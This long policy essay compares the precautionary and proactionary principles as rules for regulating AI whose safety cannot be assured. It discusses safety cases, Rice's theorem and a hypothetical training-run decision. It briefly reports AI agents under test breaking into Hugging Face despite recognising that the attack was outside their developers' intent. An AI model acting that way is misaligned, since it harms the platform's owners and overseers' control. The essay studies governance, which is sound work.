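# The precautionary and proactionary principles applied to AI whose safety cannot be assured

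## What are the two principles, and what is unassurable AI?

The precautionary and proactionary principles are rules for deciding what to do about a new technology when science cannot yet settle whether it will bring great benefit or great harm. The precautionary principle, in its strict forms, holds an activity back until its proponents have shown that it is safe enough. The proactionary principle lets innovation go ahead until those who want to restrict it have made their case. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) liken precaution to treating a technology as guilty until proven innocent, and proaction to treating it as innocent until proven guilty.

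Each principle is a family of rules. Precaution comes from environmental and health policy, and its wordings differ so much that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural. Under weak precaution, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection. Strong precaution requires the proponent of an activity to prove that it is safe, and super-strong precaution bars the activity until science shows that no harm will occur. A government that paid for safety research while AI development continued as before could satisfy weak precaution, but it would violate strong precaution.

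The futurist philosopher Max More developed the proactionary principle, which he divides into nine component principles in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). The first is freedom to innovate, with the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. The others include openness, proportionality and a full account of the opportunities that would be lost under a restriction. Permissionless innovation, a closely related principle from the policy writer Adam Thierer, allows experiments by default unless there is a compelling case that they would cause serious harm. The innovation principle, which its supporters have promoted in the European Union since 2013, is much weaker and only requires regulators to assess how any proposed regulation would affect innovation. An interviewee in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* would keep precaution as a side constraint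 on a generally proactionary regime, provided that those who invoke it in a particular case carry the burden of proof.

### Alignment, assurance and the safety case

When applied to AI, both principles depend on what people can show about the systems they build, and showing this is harder for AI than for most machines. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automatic process adjusts a huge number of internal settings until the system's outputs score well on examples or on human feedback. The finished system may work very well even if nobody, including its makers, can say what it will do in situations its training did not cover.

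Alignment means that an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including in unfamiliar situations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it somewhat more broadly to include human values and norms, and adds that whose values count depends on the context. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), the evaluator METR classed this as a misalignment incident because agents recognised that the attack lay outside what their developers intended and took part anyway. Großmann also warns against judging alignment by results, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

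Assurance is justified confidence, open to outside checking, that a system meets a stated safety standard. A developer's sincere belief does not count, nor does a good safety record that might be due to luck. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, sets out four levels of assurance. At the higher levels, auditors assume less and check more claims directly, to rule out deception by the company as well as honest error.

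Dangerous industries usually assure safety through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and fields including aviation, car-making and healthcare now use it. They criticize AI developers for using the term while omitting much of what a safety case requires. Too often, developers make the argument at the end of development, and it amounts to saying that they looked for problems and found none. Engineers defend the safety of an aircraft engine by the design decisions they made from the start, and tests such as firing birds into the engine are one step among many. Test flights without a crash would not be enough to justify accepting the engine.

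So finding no fault in an AI system does not show that it is safe, and it is just as important that failing to show safety does not establish danger. In 2025, several AI companies had models that they had shown to be neither safe nor dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released these models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though the tests had not established that they would.

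An unassurable AI is a system whose safety no available method can assure. The term describes the state of the evidence, so a system that would never hurt anyone could still be unassurable.

### Three meanings of "unassurable"

People who say that nobody can assure the safety of advanced AI may mean any of three things. Under strict precaution, the difference determines how long a refusal would last.

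The mildest claim is that nobody has assured the system yet, although the methods exist or researchers can see roughly how to develop them. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outside assessors mostly rely on public information. A company could change that by opening its records. In this case, refusing to allow the system would only delay it until the work is done.

A stronger claim is that no one can assure a system trained with present methods. Developers cannot train directly on what people want, so they train on stand-ins such as human ratings, comparisons between answers, and written principles. Großmann argues that these stand-ins may fail to capture the real objective, and that a system trained hard to score well on them can drift away from it. The system must also extend what it learned from a finite set of examples to situations that nobody foresaw. If this is right,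 more testing of the same kind of system will not help much, but a different way of building AI might. A refusal would last until someone found one.

The strongest claim is that assurance is impossible in principle, and the argument for it is mathematical. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

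To see why, suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never outputs instructions for a bomb". For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q silently and prints the instructions only when Q finishes. Running the checker on the new program would then show whether Q ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Rice's theorem is sound, but it covers less than the phrase "impossible in principle" suggests. It rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but someone can still prove something about a particular program, especially one designed to be easy to check. Großmann, who is not optimistic about alignment, concedes the same about worst-case results in general. For simpler neural networks, whose computations always end, a computer could answer the question, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known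 method stays fast in every case as the network grows. All these results concern guarantees over the full range of possible inputs. Rice's theorem does not rule out good evidence that failures are very rare under stated conditions of use.

If the strongest claim did hold for some class of systems, strict precaution would leave a choice between permanently banning that class and lowering the standard.

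### Burden, standard and default

Arguments about the two principles often conflate three things that a criminal trial keeps separate. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if the question stays undecided, which in a trial is the prosecution. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, which for a criminal conviction is beyond reasonable doubt. The default is what happens while the evidence has not met that standard, which in a trial means the defendant goes free.

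*Affirmative safety* (2024) observes that in industries with long experience of managing high risks, the developer or manufacturer must show that an activity keeps risk below an acceptable level. That standard is well short of certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that reversing the burden of proof obliges a proponent to prove absolute safety; the proponent has to prove safety only "to a certain threshold". Whether an AI system counts as unassurable therefore depends on the threshold someone sets. Two people may agree that the developer bears the burden of proof and still disagree about every actual system, because one would accept a year of clean tests and the other would accept only a mathematical proof.

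A default can also allow limited use. When toxicologists lack data on humans, they take the dose that looked acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100. People may then use the substance up to that lower dose until better data arrive. AI has no settled equivalent of that factor, so the choice tends to be between continuing to build it and stopping.

Any rule for deciding before the facts are in will sometimes stop a system that would have been safe or permit one that turns out to be catastrophic. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a paper on AI governance, compares these errors to a regulator wrongly showing a red or a green light. Antivirus software makes the same two errors when it blocks a harmless program or lets a virus through. In both cases, a stricter rule applied to the same evidence reduces mistaken permissions but increases mistaken stops, and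 only better evidence reduces both. A catastrophe would be obvious, but nobody sees the medicines or discoveries that a mistakenly stopped system would have produced.

If regulators knew how likely each error was, they could weigh one against the other. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Passengers can refuse with confidence because they know the odds. Häggström notes that no reliable estimates of that kind exist for the release of new AI models. This is deep uncertainty, in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot defend any probabilities for them. People still offer estimates, and Häggström himself judges that the current risk of human extinction from AI runs to double-digit percentages. But such figures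 lack a basis that would oblige someone with a very different estimate to give it up.

### A plain case

Suppose a developer asks a regulator for permission to train an AI system far more capable than any before it. The company has tested its earlier, weaker models and fixed the faults it found, but no test can establish that the new one is safe. Critics can describe how such a system might escape human control, but no one can show that it would. The system may greatly speed up medicine and science, or it may cause an irreversible catastrophe, and no one can defend a probability for either outcome. The regulator must still decide whether to allow the training.

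The request covers training as well as public release because a system can cause harm before it is released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested. Feakins and colleagues likewise want the safety argument to begin with the earliest design decisions. The plain case leaves out further complications that real regulators would face, such as a rival abroad who might build the same system first.

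A regulator who follows strong precaution refuses to let training start until the developer shows that the system would be safe, which the developer has not done. A regulator who follows the proactionary principle permits training because the critics had to justify a restriction and have not. The two regulators agree on every fact about the system, the tests and the possible outcomes, but disagree about whether the developer or the critics should lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

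Milder versions of the principles need not conflict. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* argues that the weak forms of precaution and of the innovation principle are compatible, since both amount to counting all the losses from both errors. The law paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes a reading of precaution that would justify a regulator in refusing but not require it to. Holbrook and Briggle go further and hold that even the original two principles differ only in degree. They point out that More does not recommend acting in total ignorance, so the question is how much to learn before acting. This is persuasive where assurance is merely late, because the two sides can then negotiate how many tests must come first, but much less so if no amount of testing would be enough.

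## What does the precautionary principle require?

The regulator who refuses the training run in the plain case is applying a strict version of the precautionary principle. Most of the official texts are milder, and some leave a regulator free to do almost nothing. The texts differ in a few phrases, which changed a good deal between the 1970s and 2000.

### From German clean-air law to the European Commission

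The principle began in West Germany as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of foresight. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle* traces it to clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s. German authorities could already prevent damage that they foresaw with reasonable probability. According to *Precautionary principle* (2021), a summary by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, the new principle let the state act earlier, on plausible or serious indications of a risk. Whoever was causing the concern then had to refute those indications. The state could respond with anything from gathering information to prohibiting the activity.

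A nuclear case from the same period shows how strict this was. In 1972, the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium, at Kalkar. The owner of a nearby farm sued. German law allowed such a permit only if the builder took every precaution necessary in light of existing science and technology. The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It held that the authorities could license a reactor even if nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the lower it had to be.

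The countries around the North Sea adopted a version of the principle for pollution in 1987. They accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". In 1990 they went much further, promising to act on substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". The 1990 rule depends on a substance's properties and requires no proof that it has caused harm. A similar rule for AI might cover every system able to copy itself to other computers, even without evidence that any of them would.

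The most quoted wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In it, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason "for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

Six years later, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stricter version of the principle. Their statement (Science and Environmental Health Network, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998) covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment, has no condition about cost, and puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

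The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how the EU would use the principle. A regulator may invoke precaution once scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The Commission wants regulators to consider a minority scientific view if its holders are credible and reputable. The regulator may then ban the product, fund research, warn the public or do nothing. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, in most cases European consumers still have to show that a product is dangerous. Producers bear the burden of proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives, and regulators may shift it to them for other products case by case.

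### Four parts and three grades

The philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the principle has the same three parts: a kind of damage, a state of knowledge about what causes it, and a remedy. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) uses this analysis to break the Wingspread wording into its parts. The Wingspread sentence about the burden of proof adds a fourth part: who must prove what.

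The Rio wording is the standard example of weak precaution, and the Wingspread wording is the standard example of strong precaution. The environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder gave the super-strong version in 2002, when he called for preventing risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

| Version | Threat | Knowledge | Measure | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
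| North Sea declaration, 1987 | Possible damage from the most dangerous substances | Evidence of a causal link that is less than absolutely clear | Possibly controls on inputs | Not stated |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 (weak) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, without delay | Not stated |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 (strong) | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Precautionary measures of an unstated kind | On the proponent, to an unstated standard |
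| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | An identified danger, but no adequate estimate of the risk | Anything from research to a ban, within limits | Decided case by case |
| Blackwelder, 2002 (super-strong) | Significant damage to health or the environment | Uncertainty about how bad or how likely the damage is | A bar on the activity | On the proponent, who must show that no damage will occur |

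The grades become stricter in only some columns. Strong precaution applies to a threat of any harm, however small, whereas the super-strong version requires a threat of significant damage. The three grades hardly differ on knowledge, since none requires proof of danger or specifies how plausible a threat has to be. They differ mainly in the measures and proof they call for.

### The three grades and the plain case

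Rio's Principle 15 concerns only environmental damage, so it covers an AI catastrophe mostly by analogy. The Wingspread and Commission texts also cover harm to human health, which plainly includes deaths caused by an AI system.

Under weak precaution, the regulator must not dismiss the critics merely because nobody has proved the system dangerous. It also must not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cheap measures that would reduce the threat, such as outside testing or a tested way to shut the system down. The regulator may still permit the training, for instance after concluding that a halt would cost too much. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies with the Rio wording, as long as they do not cite uncertainty as their reason.

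Under strong precaution, the company may not start training, since it can offer only tests of earlier, weaker models. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the text of the Wingspread statement. The signatories called for "precautionary measures" without naming a prohibition, and they wanted regulators to examine every alternative, including no action. Refusal follows if the party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The conveners probably meant this, since they wrote that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". The developer could still ask for something else, such as permission to train a smaller system whose behaviour is easier to check.

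The strong and super-strong grades differ even when the evidence of safety is good. Suppose a developer produced a safety case showing that the chance of catastrophe was below one in a million. A regulator following strong precaution could accept it, but one following super-strong precaution could not, because some chance of damage would remain. The super-strong ban would probably be permanent even if assurance were possible in principle, since the damage also depends on what people do with the program, and a mathematical proof about the program would not cover that. The Kalkar reactor would have failed this test too. Super-strong precaution therefore bars far more than unassurable AI, and anyone who wants to stop only unassurable systems should argue for the strong grade with a high standard of proof.

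### The Commission's limits when the knowledge may never arrive

The European Commission placed five limits on precautionary measures: proportionality, non-discrimination, consistency, an examination of costs and benefits, and review. These limits apply to risk management in general, and the Commission wanted to stop governments from using precaution as an excuse to ignore them. They work well when better knowledge is expected, but several become hard to apply to AI whose safety cannot be assured.

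Proportionality means fitting the measure to the level of protection a society has chosen. Measures must not aim at zero risk, which rules out the super-strong grade, and regulators should consider milder measures that protect people equally well. The Commission adds that a total ban may be excessive in some cases and the only possible response in others. In the plain case, a milder measure might be to let the company train the system on computers with no outside connection. But to choose this over a ban, the regulator needs some reason to think it protects people equally well, and nobody can know whether the isolation would hold without knowing what the system could do. Proportionality can therefore lead to a ban, even though it is meant to make bans rarer.

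Consistency requires measures similar to those in equivalent areas where the science is complete, but it is not obvious which area is equivalent to advanced AI. Comparing it with ordinary software suggests almost no prior control, while comparing it with nuclear reactors suggests requiring a licence before construction. Non-discrimination is easier to apply. A regulator could not refuse a foreign company's system and permit a domestic one about which people know just as little.

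Regulators must examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, in the short and long term, including those that have no price. The Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations. In many disputes over chemicals this favours restriction, which protects health at the expense of profit. Restricting AI could also harm health, because a halted system might have helped to find new medicines. The Commission also asks regulators to compare the "most likely" consequences of each choice. Taken literally, this could leave out a possible but unlikely catastrophe, which is what worries the critics in the plain case.

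Review is the limit that matters most here. Under the communication, measures are provisional but have no fixed end date. They stay in place as long as the scientific data are "inadequate, imprecise or inconclusive" and the risk seems too high to impose on society. This makes sense for a food additive, because the manufacturer pays for studies and within some years the regulator can approve or reject the additive for good reasons. But if studies can never settle the question, a provisional ban becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

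The Commission tries to prevent this by requiring research to continue. For instance, where a substance needs prior approval, regulators may exceptionally allow its use in tests before anyone has evaluated the risk. That exception is much riskier for AI. A laboratory can limit a test of an additive to a small dose in a few animals, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Researchers may learn a great deal from smaller systems, though how much of that will hold for larger ones is uncertain.

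A government can also lift the ban without new evidence if it decides to accept more risk. The Commission considers the acceptable level of risk an "eminently political" question, and a measure stays in place only while society considers the risk too high. If scientists never obtain the missing knowledge, every review depends on this political choice, and it would be more honest to say so than to keep asking them whether the data have improved.

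The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* finds that periodic reviews are not common in practice, and that regulators often have little guidance on what would justify reopening a case. It also warns, citing genetically modified organisms, that a ban can strengthen the public's belief that a technology is intolerably dangerous, which makes it harder to authorise later. The OECD recommends supervised trials from which regulators can learn, except where the risks are existential or globally catastrophic. The exception is sensible, since nobody can learn from a trial that ends in a global catastrophe, but it rules out trials in the cases where a ban is most likely to be hard to lift. Regulators could at least state when they impose a ban what evidence would lead them to lift it and who has to produce that evidence.

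Governments could also make it more likely that researchers obtain this knowledge. *Do not only apply precaution afterwards*, from the Dutch Rathenau Instituut, notes that certainty about some technologies is difficult or impossible to obtain, sometimes because scientists lack the methods or models to interpret the risks. The institute wants precaution to guide development as well as provide a safety net afterwards. Funders could, for example, require a research programme to pay for critical counter-research. The institute mentions AI only in passing, but the idea suits systems whose safety cannot be assured because of how developers build them. Long before anyone asks for permission to train a very large system, governments could fund designs that are easier to check.

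### Attempts to make the principle precise

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, tries to turn these scattered ideas into a usable method. Its most basic element is a rule for choosing decision procedures, which says that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. This is close to the Rio wording, which critics call trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty. Steel thinks the rule has real consequences, since it excludes any decision procedure that uncertainty can paralyse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so Steel's rule is a reason not to rely on it when nobody has them. The encyclopedia also gives a reason to doubt that everyone already follows the weak principle, which is that opponents of regulation have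 often argued that a link between an activity and a harm was not yet proved. Asbestos is a well-known case of waiting too long for such proof.

Steel treats the three parts that Manson identified as adjustable. A "version" of the principle is any statement that a given harm, known with a given degree of certainty, justifies a given precaution. Steel separates this from the question of whether a regulator must follow the resulting advice, though the philosopher Per Sandin counts that obligation as another part of the principle.

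Proportionality determines which versions of the principle are acceptable, and Steel defines it by two tests. Consistency requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test. To apply these tests, a regulator sets a safety target, counts any failure to meet it as harm, and then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still produces consistent recommendations.

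Suppose the regulator's target is to avoid an irreversible global catastrophe, and it starts with the least demanding standard, which bans any activity that could possibly cause one. This standard forbids the training run. It also forbids the ban, because a ban could possibly lead to catastrophe too, perhaps by leaving the world without a system that could have stopped a terrible pandemic. The standard therefore fails the consistency test. The regulator then raises it to require a credible mechanism with some evidence behind it. Critics of the training run might point to systems that have already broken out of tests. If supporters have no comparable evidence that a ban would be catastrophic, the ban passes the consistency test. The regulator then checks whether a less burdensome measure, such as a limit on the size of training runs, would meet the same target.

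Under Steel's consistency test, a regulator cannot demand strong evidence about the dangers of a ban while accepting speculation about the dangers of AI, or the reverse. The test alone cannot show whether a ban on advanced AI would pass, because that depends on what would be lost by stopping.

Alan Randall's more compact formula, as reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that regulators should use "a remedy more potent than R" once the evidence for a threat is stronger than E and the threat is more serious than T. Randall wants a remedy to produce knowledge as well as protection. The more regulators are likely to learn from a remedy, the less evidence of danger they need before using it. Allowing a developer to train in small steps under outside observation is therefore easier to justify than a ban that also ends the research, unless the steps would never reveal what regulators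 need to know.

### Is the principle too vague to guide anyone?

Turner and Hartzell argue that the Wingspread wording does not settle who pays for the precaution, how much precaution is too much, or what to do when protecting human health would damage the environment. It also sets no threshold for how much evidence is needed to call something a threat. If the slightest indication is enough, every risky activity is a threat, but if the principle requires solid evidence, it no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, which is the situation it was meant for. They tried several repairs and concluded that making the principle more precise makes it less plausible.

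They also note that "precautionary measure" can mean abstaining from the activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm, or repairing it afterwards. In the plain case, these would be not training the system, training it behind strong barriers, restricting who can use it, and setting up a compensation fund. A fund is useless after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate. Judging whether barriers or restrictions would work requires some understanding of the system, and the regulator has very little. Abstaining is the only one of the four that prevents harm from this system without anyone having to understand it. So the less people understand the system, the more a vague call for precaution tends to become a call to stop, even though its wording doesn't specify that.

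The charge of vagueness fits some of the three grades better than others. Super-strong precaution is clear but forbids too much. Weak precaution is clear about which excuse it rules out but gives almost no guidance on what to do. Vagueness is most damaging to strong precaution, because the verdict depends on a standard of proof that the Wingspread signatories did not state.

In the Kalkar case, a lower court wanted parliament to write more concrete criteria for breeder reactors. The German Federal Constitutional Court replied that open terms such as "existing scientific knowledge" were better for safety than fixed rules, which would soon fall behind the technology. Agencies and courts would fill in the details as knowledge grew. The OECD similarly treats the precautionary principle as a guide to judgement that cannot produce automatic decisions.

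This is a good answer for most technologies, since the same could be said of legal terms like "reasonable care", but it is weaker for advanced AI. The German agencies could work out what "existing scientific knowledge" required by asking nuclear engineers what a safe reactor needed. An AI regulator who asks the equivalent question will find that experts disagree about which evidence would show that a very capable system is safe, and about whether such evidence can exist. Until that changes, someone has to set the threshold with little help from science. A developer who has to meet strong precaution cannot know what to prove before the threshold is set.

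## What does the proactionary principle require?

The first part of Max More's proactionary principle puts the burden of proof on the critics. The rest gives rules for how to weigh risks, whose interests count and when to reconsider a decision, and some of these rules make it harder to allow the training run in the plain case.

### From a bioethics dispute to a general rule

The principle began as a reply to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003), in which advisers to US President George W. Bush asked what people should use biotechnology for. The Extropy Institute, a Texas organisation whose members hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, thought the report ultraconservative. The institute promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both the report and the precautionary principle in its *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004).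 The Extropy Institute (2004) then held the Vital Progress Summit, an online debate, from 15 to 29 February. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, called technology a "double-edged sword" that brings longer lives along with new dangers.

More based the principle on these discussions, and his main examples were medicines, chemicals and genetically modified crops. Doctors can stop prescribing a harmful drug, and a government can lift its ban on a useful pesticide. Several of the principle's components make most sense for technologies like these, where people can notice a mistake and reverse it.

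More's first version of *The Proactionary Principle* had seven components and imposed duties only "when restrictive measures are proposed". In version 1.2, dated 29 July 2005, the duties fall on anyone considering "whether and how to develop, deploy, or restrict new technologies", so a developer has duties even if nobody has proposed a restriction. More also added components on openness, simplicity and periodic review, and told decision makers to consider "no action" among their options. He said this version had nine components but listed ten.

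On 8 November 2005, More circulated another draft of *The Proactionary Principle* for comment. He added a component that people who weigh values differently should be able to make their own tradeoffs whenever feasible. To keep the total at ten, he moved the preference for known over hypothetical threats, which had been a separate rule in July, into the list of priorities. There it applied only to the choice among measures against unwanted side effects, alongside the priority for human life.

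### The ten components in the plain case

Here are the July 2005 components in More's order, with the effect of each in the plain case.

| Component | What it requires | Effect in the plain case |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Anyone who proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof | Favours training |
| Objectivity | An explicit, structured procedure that relies on science, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate | Favours outside review of the company's plans |
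| Comprehensiveness | Comparing all reasonable options, including no action, and counting lost opportunities and follow-on effects | Could favour either side |
| Openness | Considering the interests of everyone who may be affected, and hearing from them | Favours a wide consultation, since a catastrophe could affect everyone |
| Simplicity | Methods no more complex than necessary | Little |
| Triage | Dealing with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones | Favours training |
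| Symmetrical treatment | Judging technological and natural risks on the same basis, and counting the benefits of technology in full | Could favour either side |
| Proportionality | Considering a restriction only if the potential impact has "both significant probability and severity" | Favours training |
| Prioritisation | Putting human life before other species, health before the environment, immediate threats before distant ones, and more certain or irreversible threats before others | Mixed |
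| Renewal | Setting a trigger for revisiting the decision | Makes a ban temporary, but cannot undo a catastrophe |

Proportionality helps the company most. Critics might meet the burden of proof with fairly modest evidence, but proportionality requires that evidence to show a significant probability of harm, and in the plain case nobody can defend any probability at all. Severity is a separate condition, so a huge possible loss cannot make up for a low probability. An analyst who multiplied probability by severity would reach a different result. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, the same as a disaster certain to kill 8 million. More does not say whether one in a thousand is "significant". His summary of the principle, which favours measures with "the highest payoff relative to their costs", is closer to the analyst's method than to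 the two-part test.

Triage, which puts known threats before hypothetical ones, also favours the company. The diseases that the system might help to cure are known threats, while the catastrophe that the critics fear is still hypothetical. But triage favours the company less than it would have in 2005, because misbehaviour by AI agents under test has been a known threat since the Hugging Face break-in.

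The priorities for human life and for irreversible harm favour restraint, since human extinction would be the extreme case of both. But More wrote them for "choosing among measures", and by that stage the proportionality test may have excluded every measure that restricts the company. He also ranks irreversible impacts above transient ones and, in the same clause, more certain threats above less certain ones. An AI catastrophe would be irreversible but is far from certain, and More gives no way to weigh irreversibility against certainty. A reader of Econlib (2007), an economics website, sensibly suggested adding "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal). Irreversibility would then decide only between threats that are otherwise alike, but the regulator in the plain case has to compare very different ones.

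The duty to consider "no action" is ambiguous, because it could mean that a company doesn't train the system or that a regulator doesn't restrict the company. More's use of the phrase in a series of blog posts that includes *Perils, Part 6* (2010) is closer to the second meaning. Both readings are possible because version 1.2 covers people who develop technology as well as people who restrict it. The company should at least compare training with not training, and count the effects on people who are not involved.

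Max More usually uses symmetrical treatment to defend technology, because people fear synthetic chemicals more than equally dangerous natural ones. It could also support the critics, since a government that prepares for a pandemic that may never come should take an equally unproven threat from AI just as seriously. The November component on tradeoffs raises a different difficulty. A patient can choose a risky operation for herself, but people cannot choose their own exposure to a global catastrophe, so one company's decision sets the risk for everyone.

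A regulator who applied the components as More wrote them would probably permit the training and then discuss how to do it. More (2006) describes the principle as biased against neither innovation nor caution, and points out that there are better and worse ways to test a technology and plan for contingencies. The regulator could suggest training the system in stages while outside experts watched. But if the company objected, the regulator would also have to justify each of these conditions, with equally thin evidence. This makes the principle hard to call neutral, because those who want restrictions lose whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

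### More's six objections to precaution

Max More accuses supporters of the precautionary principle of assuming the worst about technology, neglecting established dangers, supposing that restrictions do no harm, ignoring the benefits of technology, illegitimately shifting the burden of proof, and bypassing the common law. He had drugs, crops and pesticides in mind. Some of these objections are equally strong against a ban on advanced AI, but others hold only if people can still correct a mistake.

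The objections about harmful restrictions and lost benefits remain fully valid. More's best example is rotavirus, which he reports was killing about 600,000 children a year. The first vaccine went on sale in 1998, but the manufacturer withdrew it after nine months because of a link to bowel obstruction, perhaps one extra case for every 32,000 infants vaccinated. No other vaccine was available for five years. An AI regulator could make an equally deadly mistake by stopping a system that would have been safe. The vaccine case also shows a difference, however, because another manufacturer developed and tested a new vaccine, so the world could reverse the mistake, though too late for many children.

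Max More objects that people imagine the worst outcome of a technology while assuming that forgoing it could not be disastrous. He is partly right, but the remedy is to consider the worst outcomes of both choices, and for AI those still include a catastrophe that the regulator must take into account.

More also wants society to spend its limited resources on real dangers before hypothetical ones. This works if people can return to a hypothetical danger once there is more evidence, but it fails if the first conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe. Refusing a training run takes little money away from fighting malaria. It might delay AI research that would help against malaria, but that is the earlier objection about lost benefits.

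More calls it illegitimate to shift the burden of proof away from those who want restrictions, but he is assuming that the burden belongs to them, which is the point in dispute. He fairly complains that activists can raise a frightening question with little effort and that a company may then spend years answering it. A regulator could address this by requiring critics to describe a credible mechanism for the harm before the company has to respond.

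Of More's objections to the precautionary principle, the one based on the common law is the weakest against an irreversible catastrophe. More prefers the common law because it makes people pay for the harm they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. That requires a surviving victim, a working court and a defendant with enough money. The common law is also less favourable to innovators than he suggests. In May 2004, Stephen Gordon, commenting on a website that had reprinted parts of *The Proactionary Principle*, explained the objection with Judge Learned Hand's formula from a 1947 negligence case. Under the formula, a careful person takes a precaution if its burden, B, is less than P × L, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. When L is the loss of everyone, even a very small P can justify a very burdensome precaution, but the formula gives no answer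 when nobody knows P.

More wrote in 2010 that his point was "not that precautionary restrictions are never justified". He also observed, correctly, that an irreversible effect may still be insignificant. Burning a log is an example. But this observation does not address a harm that leaves no one able to repair it, and More's advice to learn by acting assumes that people will still be there to correct their mistakes.

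### Later versions of the principle

The technology writer Kevin Kelly cut More's list to five components in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*: anticipation, continuous assessment, ranking of risks, rapid compensation for harm, and redirecting technologies instead of prohibiting them. Kelly agrees with AI's critics that testing can never prove a technology safe. Early drivers worried about exploding engines, but the worst effects of cars, such as pollution, appeared only when cars were widespread. Kelly concludes that people should try out new technologies at once and keep testing them for as long as they exist. He is right that testing cannot prove safety, but assurance requires less than proof, and engineers can often provide it for a bridge before it opens. Compensation and redirection also work only if people survive to be compensated or to redirect the technology.

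In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska go further than More and treat risk as an opportunity. An essay from the Lifeboat Foundation takes the same attitude to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that destroys humanity to collect paper clips. The essay criticises him for concentrating on the worst consequences instead of the opportunities such an upheaval would create, and considers AI much more likely to eliminate a substantial part of humanity than all of it. Even if that is right, it is a poor argument for proceeding. Survivors might learn from the disaster, but most of the dead would never have agreed to the risk. More at least treats such deaths as a harm to weigh against the benefits.

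Thierer's permissionless innovation has the same default as More's principle but a clearer exception for extreme harms. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) proposes that courts, product recalls and consumer protection law address most harms from AI after they occur. Regulators cannot foresee most failures, so rules written in advance would restrict harmless products and still miss some dangerous ones. But Thierer accepts the strictest controls where potential harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already meet that standard.

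Thierer's exception joins its conditions with "or", so read literally it would allow a regulator to stop the training in the plain case, where the possible harm is irreversible and catastrophic but nobody can show that it is highly probable. But he also says that critics must prove a risk through cost-benefit analysis, and may not simply hypothesise it. Critics can probably prove how bad the harm would be, but the exception does not help them if they must also prove how likely it is. The case of autonomous weapons does not settle whether he requires this, because those weapons are designed to kill people.

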